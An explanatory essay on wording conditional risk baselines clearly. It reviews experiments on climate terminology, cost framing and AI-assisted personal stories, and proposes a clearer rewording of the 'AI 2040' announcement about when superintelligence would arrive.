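Researchers working with the IPCC interviewed 20 people about eight terms from its reports, such as "mitigation" and "tipping point", and proposed clearer wordings for the ones people misunderstood, but didn't test the new wordings. Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) tested them with 285 people in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people’s understanding*, and published their analysis plan in advance. Half read eight sentences with the IPCC's terms, and half read the same sentences with the terms reworded or explained. Everyone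 then defined each term in their own words. Coders who didn't know which version a person had read gave each definition 1 point if correct and half a point if partly correct.

The average score rose from 0.54 to 0.66. This is the most direct evidence that a change of wording improved comprehension, but the improvement was uneven:

| Term | Reworded as | Did definitions improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Removing carbon dioxide from the air | Yes |
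| Tipping points | Tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change | Yes |
| Mitigation policies | Policies that reduce emissions to stop climate change from getting worse | Not clearly |
| Adaptation | Adaptation, like adjusting to climate change | Not clearly |

Rewording improved readers' understanding of "carbon dioxide removal" the most. Many readers of the original hadn't known what was being removed or from where, and the new wording made this clear. The new wording for "adaptation" used "adjusting", which is little more than a synonym. Readers found the term easier to understand but didn't define it any better, so asking readers whether a text is clear can give a misleading result.

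Some participants may have done better simply by copying the explanation into their definition. Copying can't fully explain the improvement, because the explanation of "mitigation" also contained the answer and didn't clearly help. The participants were mostly well-educated young people, with an average age of 26, and three-quarters were from Germany, although the survey was in English. Their intentions to live more sustainably didn't change significantly.

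The experiment tested eight terms, but not "baseline", "no action" or "business as usual". "No action" has the same defect as "carbon dioxide removal", because it leaves out who doesn't act and what they don't do. "If Congress passes no new AI law" includes both. It is reasonable to expect a similar improvement from this wording, though the experiment doesn't establish one.

### Slower growth instead of a loss

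Hurlstone and colleagues found that Australians chose larger emissions cuts when the cost was shown as a smaller rise in income. Participants were expressing support for a policy, and the average cut they chose was 26% among the 120 students and 9% among the 1,200 members of the public. The effect was modest. The way the cost was shown accounted for about 4% of the variation in the students' choices and about half of 1% in the larger study.

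An increase in support needn't mean that people understood the cost better. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a car dealer raised the price of a scarce model by $200. When the dealer added a surcharge, 71% of people thought it unacceptable. When the dealer withdrew a $200 discount instead, 58% of another group thought it fair. Presumably both groups understood that buyers would pay $200 more.

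In the larger Australian study, a pie chart showing how much other people wanted to cut emissions changed participants' choices about as much as the new presentation of costs did, although the chart contained no information about costs.

The chart that showed a smaller rise presented a no-action baseline beside an action scenario. Unlike the other chart, it also marked the present level of income and showed total income, next to which a cost of about a thousand dollars may look small. Any of these features could have increased support, so the experiment doesn't show that paired charts help people understand a baseline, or even that the pairing changed their choices.

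A writer can still learn from it when the quantity has a current value. The voice fraud baseline would be harder to misread if the writer gave all three figures: 100,000 frauds a year now, 400,000 in 2030 without the licensing law, and 200,000 in 2030 with it. A voter who has seen the current figure won't expect the law to bring fraud below it.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Even a clear baseline can feel remote. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this with a program that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future.

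The participant answers questions about her circumstances. One AI component uses the answers to write the start of an event, a second predicts how the event would affect her, and a third turns both into a plot. She then continues the story herself. Whenever she pauses, a fourth component suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. The researchers didn't let it attribute thoughts or feelings to her.

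The first experiment was about science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the United States had cut the grants that train specialists. The second was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same general subject, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

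The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 would put the average program user above about 64% of the comparison group.

| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
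| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

The program made both dangers feel closer, but it clearly raised support for policy only in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect there because the subject divides Americans less. They had also replaced two attitude questions with seven sliders, so some of the difference may come from how they measured support. People who knew little about science funding changed more than those who knew a lot.

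The comparison with the expert's story is fairer in the second experiment, where the expert's satellite story also described an attack and its effects on daily life. In the first experiment, the expert's science story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so it showed what funding achieves rather than what happens without it. The program's advantage in that experiment could come from the bad news as well as from the personal details.

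Measures of closeness and support don't show whether people understood the condition. A participant could finish her story convinced that she will wait 14 months for a doctor, forgetting that this happens only if the cuts go ahead. Psychologists treat unlikelihood as one kind of distance, so a danger that feels closer may also seem more probable. That inference would be unjustified, because writing about her own family's week without electricity gives a participant no evidence about whether the grid will fail.

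Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend making AI risk personal. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public. Their results may help campaigners, but they don't show which messages people understand. Changing the subject from extinction to jobs also changes the baseline, so readers can learn what AI may do to their jobs if no one acts without learning how likely it is to kill them.

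### Labels and icon arrays

None of these experiments varied a label such as "this is not a prediction". Journalists mostly described *AI 2040* correctly as a recommendation, as its slogan did, but they had many other clues. A reader told that a 40% risk is "not a prediction" could decide that it is only a story, when it is a serious estimate of what would happen under a stated condition. "This is our estimate of the risk if no one acts, and we expect that people probably will" is longer but leaves less room for that mistake.

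The experiments didn't use icon arrays either. An icon array shows a percentage as a grid of figures, some of them shaded, that people can count. For the power grid, a writer could draw two arrays of 100 figures, one labelled "if no one acts" with 40 shaded, and the other labelled "if people act" with 10 shaded. Every figure in the first array would stand for a world in which no one acted, which might discourage readers from treating 40% as the chance that no one acts and an attack also happens. But some readers may find the arrays baffling, because the figures would stand for a hundred imaginary versions of one country, rather than for patients as in a medical icon array.

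### Rewriting one AI baseline

When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, it explained that people in the scenario delay superintelligence until 2040. Without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments, it added, superintelligence "would have happened much sooner (in 2030, to be precise)". For readers who know nothing about the subject, the group could have written:

> Suppose the US and Chinese governments take no decisive steps to slow AI development, though companies, other governments and the public may still act. We estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, would then arrive in 2030. In our scenario, the two governments instead agree to control AI together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. We recommend such a deal, but we are not predicting whether they will make one.

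| Change | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Keeps the dates and doesn't describe how fast AI would improve | Evidence on comprehension, from students who estimated the growth of an epidemic |
| States the ten-year difference | Some evidence, because many of those students gave a smaller benefit than their own figures implied |
| Explains "superintelligence" | Evidence on comprehension, from climate terms, though only some of the explanations helped |
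| Avoids "when, not if" | Evidence that the phrase doesn't raise concern, and judgement that it would hide the condition |
| Puts the condition first, in its own sentence | Judgement |
| Says who may still act | Judgement |
| Describes the deal straight after the baseline | Judgement, since the Australian charts tested support and not comprehension |
| Says that the group predicts neither a deal nor its absence | Judgement |
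| Leaves out any story about the reader's life | Judgement, since such stories make dangers feel closer but may also make them seem likelier |

The second sentence is an interpretation, and the group would have to confirm it because the announcement covered only the two governments. The phrase "in our scenario" is there because the writers chose 2040 partly to suit their story, and readers shouldn't treat the ten years as a measurement of what a deal would achieve.

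A range of dates around 2030 would improve the announcement further, and the sea-level survey suggests that it might also increase trust. The announcement gives no range, so only the group can supply one. The group could also say how likely it thinks a deal is, so that readers would not have to guess whether it considers 2030 or 2040 more realistic.

The new version is more than twice as long as the old one, so it is harder to read and journalists will shorten it. A headline has room for perhaps a dozen words, such as "Without US and Chinese action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, forecasters estimate". The condition comes first because editors usually cut from the end.
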